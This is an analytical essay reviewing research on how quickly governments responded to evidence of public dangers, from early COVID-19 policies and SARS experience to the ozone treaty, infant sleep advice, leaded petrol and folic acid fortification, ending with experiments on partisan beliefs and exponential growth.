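Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether 12 measures of preparedness were related to infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories. They estimated how many people had caught the virus by the end of September 2021 and what fraction of them had died, then adjusted for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as age, income and season. None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful relationship with either result. Countries with more trust between people,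 more trust in government and less corruption had fewer infections. If the relationship with trust is causal, raising every country to Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40 percent of infections, and raising trust in government to Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent.

These results are weak evidence about delay. Infections over 21 months depend on many decisions after the first one, and people who trust one another may follow advice whether it comes early or late. Low trust also tends to go with inequality and corruption, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused the harm. The preparedness scores may have been raised by plans that turned out to be useless, like the British influenza strategy, so it would be a mistake to conclude that laboratories and stockpiles don't matter.

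A reputation for being prepared might even have slowed governments down. Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font (2021) studied speed directly in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments’ Policy Responses*. They found that governments acted later when they expected their health systems to cope and when they expected strict measures to do serious economic damage. Governments acted faster as they learned more about the epidemic and other countries' responses.

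Governments with good health systems had reason for some confidence, because spare beds reduce the harm that a lockdown would prevent. But exponential growth makes beds much less useful than they seem. If cases double every three days, a country with twice as many beds fills them only three days later. A government that waited weeks longer because it had good hospitals was probably overconfident.

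The economic damage that ministers expected from acting is harder to classify. They may have estimated it accurately, in which case waiting was not necessarily a mistake, or they may have overlooked the damage that an uncontrolled epidemic would do to the economy anyway.

The evidence conflicts on whether better-governed countries responded faster. *Some European governments acted quickly to fight the pandemic* reports that the more effective European governments were slower, even after allowing for health care capacity, while Greece and Poland moved fast because they expected their hospitals to be overwhelmed. Abdel-Motaal and Chun (2025), in *Governance in Crisis*, compared countries worldwide and found that the better-governed ones closed schools sooner after their first case. Both findings could be right, because the difference in government between Poland and the Netherlands is not much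 like that between the Netherlands and a country with a barely functioning state.

### Copying the neighbours

In March 2020, four common measures each spread to about 80 percent of OECD countries within two weeks, although the countries had very different numbers of cases, hospital beds and old people. To explain this, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, followed 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March. They estimated a country's chance of adopting, on a given day, a measure it had not yet adopted.

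A country's daily chance of adopting the measure was 32 percent higher for each other country in its region that had already adopted it. Three more adopters would multiply the chance by 1.32³, or about 2.3. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption. Countries with more hospital beds acted later, as we would expect from the findings of Bel and colleagues.

Part of this pattern may be coincidence, since epidemics often reach neighbouring countries at about the same time. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for deaths and, in other versions of their analysis, for confirmed cases, but both are poor measures of how far the virus had spread.

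If governments really were copying one another, they may have been learning, though they can't have learned much about whether the measures worked, because most of the copying was over within two weeks and the effects of distancing took at least nine days to show. A government could learn more quickly that its neighbour was alarmed, or that parents would put up with closed schools.

Copying also makes sense for a government that learns nothing about the danger from its neighbours. Once the country next door has closed its schools, a minister is less likely to face ridicule for closing them too, and will get more of the blame if they stay open and people die. This lowers the minister's threshold for acting even if the estimate of the danger stays the same. Sebhatu and colleagues emphasise this fear of looking slow, and warn that it may have led some countries to lock down sooner than they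 needed to.

They also found that more democratic countries acted later, and Ginzburg and colleagues found that stronger democracies took longer to order a lockdown. But *The Interplay of Policy and Institutions during COVID-19* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) found that democracies responded faster in a comparison of 140 countries, and *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023), a review of the early research, lists studies with conflicting results. Nearly all OECD members are democracies, so a study of that group mostly compares strong democracies with slightly weaker ones. I would not put much weight on either result.

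### What SARS and MERS changed

The most popular explanation for fast responses is experience with earlier outbreaks. SARS killed people in ten places outside mainland China in 2003. Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Vietnam were among them, and all four reacted quickly in 2020.

Ru, Yang and Zou (2021), in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that people in countries with past SARS infections paid attention to the new virus earlier and that their governments introduced distancing policies faster. Their working paper, *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), covers Google searches in 178 countries and territories from 20 to 31 January, when most of them had no known cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, search interest in "coronavirus" averaged 9, but it was about 13 points higher in places that had had SARS cases than in comparable places that had not. The working paper also covers six kinds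 of restriction in 142 countries. As cases rose, governments in places with SARS deaths were quicker to impose all six.

The pattern also held outside Asia, which helps rule out closeness to China as the only explanation. But outside Asia, only Canada, France and South Africa had any SARS deaths. The test counts France, which had one death, as having the same experience as Hong Kong, which had 299. The looser version of the test counts the United Kingdom as experienced, although it had four cases and no deaths. Sebhatu and colleagues tried to include SARS in their own study but gave up because Canada was the only OECD country with more than 100 cases.

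Even if the relationship between experience of SARS and a faster response is real, it doesn't show what the experience changed. In Taiwan, for example, the authorities sealed off a Taipei hospital in April 2003 with about a thousand people inside. After the outbreak, Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics, strengthened its disease control law and stockpiled masks. Its vice-president in 2020, the epidemiologist Chen Chien-jen, had been health minister during SARS. Many Taiwanese wore masks without being told to, and they would probably not have forgiven a government that let another outbreak spread.

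South Korea had only three SARS cases and learned mainly from MERS, a more deadly coronavirus that infected 186 people there in 2015 and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, which caused public outrage. New laws then required officials to disclose such information, gave them more power to trace patients through phone and bank card records, and allowed emergency approval of new tests. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, health officials called in more than 20 companies and asked them to develop a test. They approved the first one on 4 February.

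A bad outbreak therefore changes almost every part of the threshold model at once. Officials think another epidemic is more likely, and politicians remember who was blamed for the last one. The public is more willing to accept restrictions, and masks and laboratories make early action easier and more effective. All of these changes lead to faster action, so a study that records only whether a country had SARS can't separate their effects.

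Taiwan's inspection of passengers on 31 December took no stockpile and very little money, but officials had to find a brief report of a few dozen pneumonia cases suspicious enough to act on. This suggests that their beliefs had changed. The Google searches also suggest a change in beliefs, because people were paying attention before their own countries had an outbreak. However, an attentive public also puts pressure on its government, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of beliefs from that of public pressure.

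The role of capacity is easier to see in testing. The United States and South Korea found their first cases at about the same time, and both authorised a test on 4 February. But the American authorisation covered only the CDC's own kit, which proved faulty, and until the end of the month other laboratories generally needed approval to use their own tests. Officials in both countries were worried enough in early February to want a test, but South Korea also had a quick way to get private companies to supply one.

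To separate the causes, we would need to know what probability of disaster officials in different countries estimated in January. British civil servants gave their worst case a 10 percent probability. If Taiwanese officials read the same reports and estimated 40 percent, that would mean SARS had changed their beliefs. If they also estimated 10 percent but acted anyway, the explanation would be their laws, supplies or incentives. Countries that reformed their laws after an outbreak elsewhere would also be useful evidence, because they gained the capacity to respond without the fear caused by having an outbreak themselves.

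There are also many exceptions. Israel was in the fastest third of OECD countries for eight of the ten measures in the study by Ginzburg and colleagues, despite having no SARS deaths to learn from. In 2005, the United Kingdom wrote a plan for a coronavirus pandemic in response to SARS, but Tang and colleagues note that it later went missing.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, compared 80 countries and found no reliable benefit from past experience of an epidemic. They looked for combinations of conditions that led to low or high losses, measured as years of life lost to COVID-19 by 6 January 2021. Past experience was part of one combination that led to low losses, found in Cuba and Romania, but also part of two that led to high losses, found in countries such as the United Kingdom, Spain and Argentina. Japan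 and Kenya had low losses without such experience.

This objection is weaker than it appears. Chen and colleagues counted any experience of SARS, MERS, Ebola or Zika, which gave more than half of their countries a past epidemic. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes, so a government learns little about masks or contact tracing from an outbreak. Years of life lost are also a poor guide to the speed of a first response. Greece imposed distancing swiftly in March 2020 but is in one of the high-loss groups, because most of its COVID-19 deaths that year came in November and December. The study does show that having had a past epidemic is not enough. The experience probably has to be severe, recent and similar to the new threat.

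### Sweden and its neighbours

The Nordic countries are much more alike than Taiwan and Britain. They are all rich democracies with high levels of trust, and none had suffered a serious SARS outbreak. Denmark announced on 11 March 2020 that it would close its schools, and Norway did the same a day later. Finland followed on 16 March, with exceptions for some younger children. Sweden kept its primary schools open and never ordered its restaurants to close.

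The contrast is smaller than Sweden's reputation suggests. Iceland also kept primary schools open, and none of the five countries ordered a national lockdown as Ginzburg and colleagues define it. Still, Sweden's policy was clearly different, and the obvious explanation is that its experts judged the evidence differently. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, knew about the virus but disagreed about L, the loss that stricter measures would avoid. He doubted that closing schools would help much and preferred voluntary measures that people could sustain for a long time.

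Expert opinion in Denmark and Norway was fairly similar to that in Sweden. The Danish Health Authority had not recommended the closures that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced. Norway's Institute of Public Health had not recommended closing schools either, although another health agency had. The Danish government acted before its experts thought the evidence was strong enough, while the Swedish government mostly left the judgment to its experts. So part of the difference between the countries' responses came from who made the decision and how much proof they required.

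Swedish law may have contributed to the country's Covid-19 strategy. Sweden has a long tradition of independent agencies, and its constitution does not provide for a state of emergency in peacetime. *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance* considers whether this constitutional setting explains the strategy better than a failure to treat the virus as a threat does.

A lack of legal power cannot be the whole reason for Sweden's mild policy, at least after April 2020. That month, parliament gave the government temporary power to close places such as restaurants and shopping centres, but the government never used it before it expired at the end of June. Ministers either agreed with Tegnell or found it safer to follow him than to overrule him.

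### American governors

American states had even more information in common. Their governors received the same CDC guidance and watched the same news, but each could decide when to order people to stay at home. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes research by Christopher Adolph and colleagues, who found that Republican governors were slower to issue these orders and to require masks.

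US governors differed by party in their use of stay-at-home orders, but they also copied each other a great deal. According to *Following the Science?*, more than half of the orders came in the six days from 23 to 28 March. Governors responded most to when other states acted, but also to the number of cases relative to hospital capacity. Eight governors never issued an order.

Party control is an imperfect measure of incentives. The virus reached several Democratic-led states first, so their governors had more reason to act quickly. Republican governors may also have thought the virus less dangerous or placed more value on personal freedom, which would raise their threshold for acting without any mistake or selfish motive. Some Republican governors also acted early, including Mike DeWine of Ohio, who was among the first governors in the country to close schools.

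Voters' attitudes seem to partly explain when governments responded. *Public Interest in Preventive Measures of Coronavirus Disease 2019* found that stay-at-home orders came later in states where the public showed less interest in precautions such as distancing and hand washing. Governors in those states might have delayed to please voters, or they might have shared voters' view of the virus.

*Creatures of the state?* counted 163 US counties, with a combined population of about 75 million, that issued stay-at-home orders between 16 March and 2 April, before their states did. Metropolitan counties were especially likely to act before the state when their politics differed from the state's. Officials in these counties had the same national information as the governor but answered to different voters. However, big cities also had more cases and more crowded housing, so they had better reasons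 to act first.

The delay over masks is harder to blame on missing information. The CDC began recommending face coverings in early April 2020, and a mask mandate costs far less than closing businesses. If Republican governors had been slow in March only because the evidence was uncertain, the gap between the parties should have shrunk as the evidence improved. The gap persisted, which suggests that incentives, values or motivated beliefs also contributed.

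An election decided almost by chance would give a cleaner test, because it changes the governor without changing the voters. In November 2019, a Democrat narrowly beat Kentucky's Republican governor while Republicans easily won every other statewide race. *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY’s early COVID-19 experience* (Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues, 2021) used this result to study the effects of early restrictions in a conservative state. A few dozen such elections could show how much of the delay depended on the governor and how much on the voters, but not whether the governors differed in what they believed or in what they stood to lose.

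## When settled evidence was followed by fast action, and when it was not

Comparing problems rather than countries may show whether governments act faster once the evidence is strong. Admirers of the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer often cite it as proof that governments do.

Cases in which governments acted quickly on settled evidence show little unless they are compared with failures in which the evidence was about as strong. Suppose scientists settle fifty questions about public dangers, and governments act quickly on ten and neglect the other forty. Someone who studied only the ten would conclude that good evidence leads to action. In hindsight, people may also be tempted to say that the evidence was settled just before the government acted.

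### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Because the reactions do not use up the chlorine, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

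Some companies and the US government acted quickly, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in its sprays in 1975 and other firms followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. DuPont, the world's largest producer, had asked for a delay of two or three years for more research, and had promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

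In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that 16 percent of the ozone would disappear, and the EPA then proposed controls on other uses of CFCs. By 1983 the academy had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer that opened over Antarctica each spring. No model had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine was responsible. The next year two DuPont employees calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000.

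Aircraft measurements proved that chlorine was causing the hole, but only after the treaty. According to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists who had reviewed the measurements, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. In June 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

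### Science, profit and bargaining

DuPont's managers said they based their decision on the science, and one testified that nobody discussed money that week. The trends report almost certainly affected the timing, since CFCs did not become less profitable between 4 and 24 March. But DuPont knew that the report also made stricter regulation more likely.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already chosen its course in 1986, largely for commercial reasons. CFCs had earned little since the aerosol ban. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms could make them. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. It also wanted a treaty because American rules alone would have left its European rivals free to keep selling CFCs.

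This explains what DuPont stood to gain, but not why it waited until 1986. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, when the company helped organise resistance to the EPA's proposal. The main changes by 1986 were faster growth in CFC use, the discovery of the ozone hole and a greater threat of regulation, which depended on the science. DuPont was also taking a risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away. Electronics manufacturers later switched to other cleaning methods instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement.

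Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, puts more weight on bargaining under uncertainty. An international assessment had narrowed the scientific dispute, and a group of American officials used it to press for cuts of up to 95 percent. Most European governments wanted little more than a cap. The 50 percent cut was a compromise, smaller than the immediate 85 percent cut that EPA officials had said was needed to stop chlorine from accumulating.

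One reason the United States didn't wait for proof, according to the economist Scott Barrett in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), is that the expected benefits far exceeded the cost. Barrett uses figures from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which accompanied the American rules. The treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and yield benefits of about $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be about $1,373 billion.

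With those figures, the threshold for acting alone was 21/1,373, or about 1.5 percent. The benefits depend on uncertain forecasts of deaths far in the future, but even if the EPA overstated them tenfold, the threshold would be only about 15 percent. Few countries have such a strong reason to go first on climate policy, where more of the benefit goes abroad.

These accounts are largely compatible. Forecasts moved policy in both directions between 1974 and 1988, which is good evidence that beliefs mattered. Because acting was cheap compared with the harm, governments could start on the basis of a forecast alone. Poorer countries had less reason to join, so in 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help them pay.

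A comparable failure occurred under the same treaty with methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil before planting strawberries and other crops. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2005, but American growers kept winning exemptions until 2016. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* links the delay to weak economic incentives for a phase-out in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because oceans also release methyl bromide and scientists were less sure how much farming contributed. But the type of harm and the treaty were the same, so neither can explain why the methyl bromide phase-out was slower.

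### Cases with few organised opponents

For decades, childcare books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, though no industry made money from it. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* changed its advice from back sleeping in 1955 to front sleeping in 1956. Spock later said the reason was that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit, but nobody had tested this claim.

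*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) pooled studies that compared babies who had died suddenly and without explanation with healthy babies. In the first two studies, published by 1970, the combined odds of death were about 2.9 times higher for babies who slept on their fronts than for those who slept on their backs. Researchers published no more studies until 1986, although several had collected data. The UK's national campaign against front sleeping began in November 1991, and such deaths fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries after similar advice. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991.

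The evidence was hardly settled by 1970. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, and one of the two researchers doubted his own result. But putting a baby to sleep on its back has no downside, so weak evidence should have been enough to stop recommending front sleeping. Doctors overestimated the risk of back sleeping because they believed it caused choking.

Front sleeping also looked less dangerous while doctors were recommending it, because families who followed medical advice tended to have babies who were safer for other reasons. The pooled odds ratio for sudden infant death with front sleeping was 2.95 in studies published before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones.

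This delay was about as close to a pure failure of belief as any in the record. A clear British study appeared in July 1990, and the campaign followed 16 months later. Finland moved more slowly. According to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*, the country never ran a broad campaign, because few babies there died this way, and it did not formally revise its guidelines until 2000.

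The response to evidence for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was much faster. In June 2020 a large British trial called RECOVERY found that the drug cut deaths from COVID-19 by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among others who needed oxygen. Many guidelines had advised against steroids, but Wellcome's *RECOVERY* says the result changed NHS policy within hours. BBC Science Focus' *Low-cost steroid dexamethasone a 'major breakthrough' in cutting COVID-19 deaths* reports that the government already had 200,000 courses in stock. The researchers estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 more people would have survived if doctors had known about the benefit from the start.

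Doctors' incentives were the same before and after the announcement, so the new information must have changed what they prescribed. But that autumn the same government rejected its scientists' call for a circuit breaker, a short lockdown that would have meant closing pubs rather than prescribing a cheap drug.

British ministers also moved quickly in March 1996 over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, although beef farmers were well organised. On 20 March the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people under 42 had developed an unfamiliar form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain (Hansard, 1996). The government's scientific advisers had concluded that day that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before 1989. Dorrell stressed that there was no proof but accepted all their recommendations immediately. Five days later, the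 advisers still could not confirm that BSE had caused the disease (Hansard, 1996).

Ministers therefore acted on a probable link within weeks of receiving the new evidence. But Britain had known about BSE in cattle since 1986, and for much of that time ministers had assured the public that beef was safe. Nicholas Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had believed the risk to people was remote and had tried too hard to prevent alarm, but had not lied. By March 1996 silence would have done little to protect farmers, because local authorities were already taking beef off school menus.

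### Where strong evidence met delay

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. By 1957 Britain's Medical Research Council had accepted that smoking caused the disease. The government banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, but smoking in enclosed workplaces remained legal in England until 2007. The delay in banning workplace smoking is less serious than it looks, because most of the evidence that smoke harms bystanders dates from the 1980s onwards.

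Tobacco companies had an interest in delay, and an executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The British government did too, because tobacco duty supplied more than a tenth of its revenue in the early 1950s. British doctors gave up smoking much faster than the general public. They knew the research and risked disease themselves by smoking, so both their beliefs and their incentives favoured quitting.

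The danger of leaded petrol was visible almost from the start. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further publicly funded research. Instead, companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research over the next four decades. As a result, it remained unclear for much longer than necessary whether the small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes harmed ordinary people.

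General Motors, whose researchers had discovered the additive, helped to end its use. To meet new limits on other pollutants, the company decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Unleaded petrol went on general sale in the United States in 1974, largely to protect the converters. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in sales of leaded petrol, which provided some of the best evidence on lead and health.

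Regulators acted on that evidence fairly quickly. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 percent by the start of 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, Britain stopped general sales in 2000, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

Folic acid is harder to explain because it had no powerful opponent. In 1991 a Medical Research Council trial of 1,817 women at high risk found that taking this B vitamin around conception prevented 72 percent of neural tube defects, which damage a baby's brain or spine. Within two years the British government was advising women to take supplements before pregnancy. But many pregnancies are unplanned, and the defects occur so early that a woman may not yet know she is pregnant. Adding the vitamin to flour reaches these women too, and the United States has required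 it in enriched flour and other enriched grain products since 1998.

UK law has required millers to add other nutrients to white flour since the 1940s. Campden BRI, a food research organisation, notes that in 2006 official advisers recommended adding folic acid. Ministers did not agree until 2021. *The Bread and Flour (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2024* make the addition compulsory from 13 December 2026, thirty-five years after the trial. The rule exempts wholemeal flour and small mills. The Northern Ireland Department of Health expects fortification to prevent around 200 cases a year across the UK, and says more than 80 countries already do it.

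Real uncertainty about side effects caused part of the delay. Extra folic acid can hide the signs of vitamin B12 deficiency in older people, and officials commissioned a review of whether it might increase the risk of bowel cancer. But officials could have learned much from North America after 1998. Joan Morris and colleagues estimated in 2016 that fortifying flour at the American level would have prevented about 2,000 affected pregnancies in Britain between 1998 and 2012.

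### Comparing the cases

The dates below on which the evidence settled are judgments, and reasonable people could move some of them by several years.

| Case | Evidence settled | Who would pay | Substitute | Could existing bodies act? | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1987–88 | Chemical firms and their customers | Ready for aerosols, not for refrigeration | Needed a treaty | Treaty came first; full phase-out agreed about 2 years later |
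| Methyl bromide, US | Early 1990s | Fruit and vegetable growers | For some crops | Yes | Over 20 years to end most exemptions |
| Infant sleep, UK | 1970 if pooled; 1990 in practice | Almost nobody | Sleeping on the back | Yes | 21 years from 1970; about 1 from 1990 |
| Dexamethasone, UK | June 2020 | The NHS, very little | None needed | Yes | Hours |
| BSE, UK | Still unproven in March 1996 | Farmers and taxpayers | Other meat | Yes | Same day as the advice, but over 9 years after BSE was found in cattle |
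| Smoking, UK | 1957 | Tobacco firms, smokers, the Treasury | None that satisfied most smokers | For advertising; workplaces needed a new law | 8 years for television advertising; 50 for English workplaces |
| Leaded petrol, US | About 1983 | Refiners and additive makers | Unleaded petrol | Yes | About 2 years to a 90 percent cut; 13 to a ban |
| Folic acid, UK | 1991 | Millers, very little | Supplements, if taken in time | Yes, once ministers changed the rules | 35 years |

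Action was usually quick when it was cheap and somebody already had the authority to take it. Better evidence had the clearest effect for dexamethasone and infant sleep, where hardly anyone had a reason to resist it. Substitutes helped partly by dividing industry. DuPont hoped to sell the replacements for CFCs, and General Motors needed unleaded petrol for its new cars.

A ready substitute was neither necessary nor sufficient for fast action. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs before refrigerator makers had a good alternative, and unleaded petrol was technically possible long before the United States required it. Organised opposition did not always delay action either, as the BSE announcement shows.

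Folic acid is the largest exception. Like dexamethasone, it was cheap, had a large randomised trial behind it and threatened no major industry. A hospital doctor could prescribe dexamethasone to a patient who might otherwise die that week, but fortification with folic acid required ministers to change almost everyone's bread. Ministers could expect blame if fortification harmed anyone, but little credit if it worked, because parents would never know that it had protected their child.

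The table probably understates the effect of incentives, because they can also delay the evidence. The American response to leaded petrol looks quick when measured from 1983, but the companies selling the additive had controlled most of the research for decades. Research on infant sleep also stalled from 1970 to 1986, even though no industry obstructed it and somebody needed only to put two published studies together.

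## Factual disputes and interests: experiments on correcting beliefs

In the historical cases, news that changed people's beliefs usually changed their incentives too. Experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can give a fact to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another.

### Do people reject facts because of the policy?

People who oppose action against a danger may dispute the facts because they dislike the policy that the facts would support. If so, they will respond to a correction by looking for another objection instead of changing their minds.

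*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) defends a version of this second view. Sarewitz starts with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on the vote count in Florida. The official margin was 537 votes, and officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. A newspaper's unofficial recount later found that either man could have won, depending on the rules for judging a ballot. Sarewitz thinks a panel of experts would have argued about those rules indefinitely, with each party favouring the methods that helped its candidate. Instead, the courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count.

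He argues that environmental disputes work much the same way. Nature is complicated enough that each side can find true facts that suit it, so more research can give them more to argue about. His best example is genetically modified food. Under world trade rules, countries could restrict it only on the basis of a scientific assessment of risk, so its opponents in Europe had to argue about safety. But in many European countries, most people surveyed said they would not buy it even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper.

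Sarewitz picked his cases to illustrate the argument, so they don't show how common such disputes are. He accepts that ozone is the most obvious candidate for a dispute that science resolved, but he gives much of the credit to diplomacy and DuPont's substitutes.

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested the idea experimentally. In one of its four studies, Republicans read a scientific forecast of global warming and a possible response to it. When the response relied on the free market, 55 percent agreed with the forecast, compared with 22 percent when it relied on government regulation. The forecast was the same, so the proposed policy must have changed what they said about it. Campbell said in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (Duke Today, 2014) that a solution can be more immediately threatening than the problem.

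Similarly, liberals expressed much more concern about violent intruders when they read that gun control would reduce the problem than when they read that it would make it worse, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014).

The 33-percentage-point gap is large, but solution aversion can't be the whole explanation, because 45 percent of Republicans did not accept the forecast even when it came with a policy they tended to like. It is also unclear whether the regulation group doubted the forecast or only refused to concede a point to the other side.

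### Paying for correct answers

One way to test whether people believe their survey answers is to pay them for being right. Suppose a Democrat knows that the economy grew under a Republican president but says in a survey that it shrank, because she wants to criticise him. If she could earn a few dollars for the correct answer, she would have a reason to give it.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber found that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 percent. Apparently, many people who didn't know the answer had been giving whichever one flattered their party. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found a similar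 effect on answers about the economy, and simply asking people to be accurate also narrowed the gap.

There are several reasons to doubt that most factual disagreement is cheerleading of this kind. If it is, correcting people's beliefs will achieve little, because they either know the facts already or have no firm belief to correct.

A paid respondent may give the answer she expects the researchers to count as correct. Someone who thinks climate scientists are frauds could still repeat their estimate to earn a dollar. The questions also had official answers, such as economic statistics, whereas in February 2020 nobody could look up how many people the new virus would kill. Payment also worked less well in a 2021 study by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, in which much of the gap between the parties remained.

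People may also be sincerely wrong because they trust partisan sources. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, asked regular viewers of two American news channels, the conservative Fox News and the liberal MSNBC, to guess a statistic such as the unemployment rate on a past date. Anyone who came within 5 percent of the official figure would win a gift card. Before guessing, viewers could watch one clip from their channel to help them, from either a news or an opinion programme. Three quarters of the Fox viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

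Seventy percent of the Fox viewers and 57 percent of the MSNBC viewers thought an opinion programme was at least as likely as the news to contain the information they needed, so expecting no clip to help probably doesn't explain why they chose the more entertaining one. Payment encourages people to report what they believe, but it doesn't make them look for information in better places.

### Two television hosts and the virus

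Bursztyn and colleagues then studied what happened when the hosts of two trusted opinion programmes disagreed about COVID-19. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity presented the most popular cable news programmes in the United States, one after the other on Fox News. In 2019, their programmes had covered much the same subjects in much the same way. From late January 2020, Carlson repeatedly warned that the virus was a serious threat, while Hannity mostly ignored it or played it down until mid-March.

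In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, people who watched Hannity reported taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often, four to five days later than other Fox viewers. Carlson's viewers reported taking them three to four days earlier. But people who did not want to worry about the virus might have preferred Hannity for that reason, so the survey alone can't show that the programmes caused the difference.

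To get around this problem, the researchers used people's viewing habits. Two towns where Fox News is equally popular may differ in when people tend to watch television. If people in one town tend to turn it on during Carlson's programme, and people in the other an hour later, when Hannity is on, the second town will see more of Hannity for reasons that have nothing to do with its opinion of the virus. These habits matter more where Fox News is more popular. The researchers measured the habits only among households watching other channels, and measured the popularity of Fox News only outside the two programmes' hours. They then combined the two measures to predict how much more of Hannity than of Carlson each area would watch.

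The study compared areas one standard deviation apart in relative viewing of Hannity, a fairly ordinary difference. The area that watched more of him had 26 percent more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 38 percent more by 4 April. The effect on cases began to fade in mid-March, after Hannity had changed his tone, as we would expect if his programme was responsible.

The evidence that the programmes affected deaths is considerably stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect. A simpler comparison, which used actual viewing and adjusted for differences between counties, found only 4 percent more deaths by 28 March, though the researchers think it understates the effect. An effect as large as 26 percent is also hard to believe because each programme had about four million viewers a night, little more than 1 percent of the population, and those viewers would have had to infect a great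 many other people.

This is still some of the best evidence that beliefs affected behaviour in the first weeks of the pandemic. Both audiences were conservative and both presenters generally supported President Trump, so party loyalty is a poor explanation for the difference. But handwashing is a private decision that takes almost no effort and probably protects the person who does it, while a governor who closes restaurants has much more to lose and faces much more opposition.

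### Understanding exponential growth

Support for measures such as closing restaurants may depend partly on how well people understand the growth in cases. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. When participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent, and conservatives made larger errors than liberals.

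In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Five doublings multiply the number by 32, but few people work this out unprompted. Lammers and colleagues asked half the participants to estimate the number for every third day along the way, and that group's final estimates were 173 percent higher than the others'. All participants had the same facts, so the error came from reasoning badly about them.

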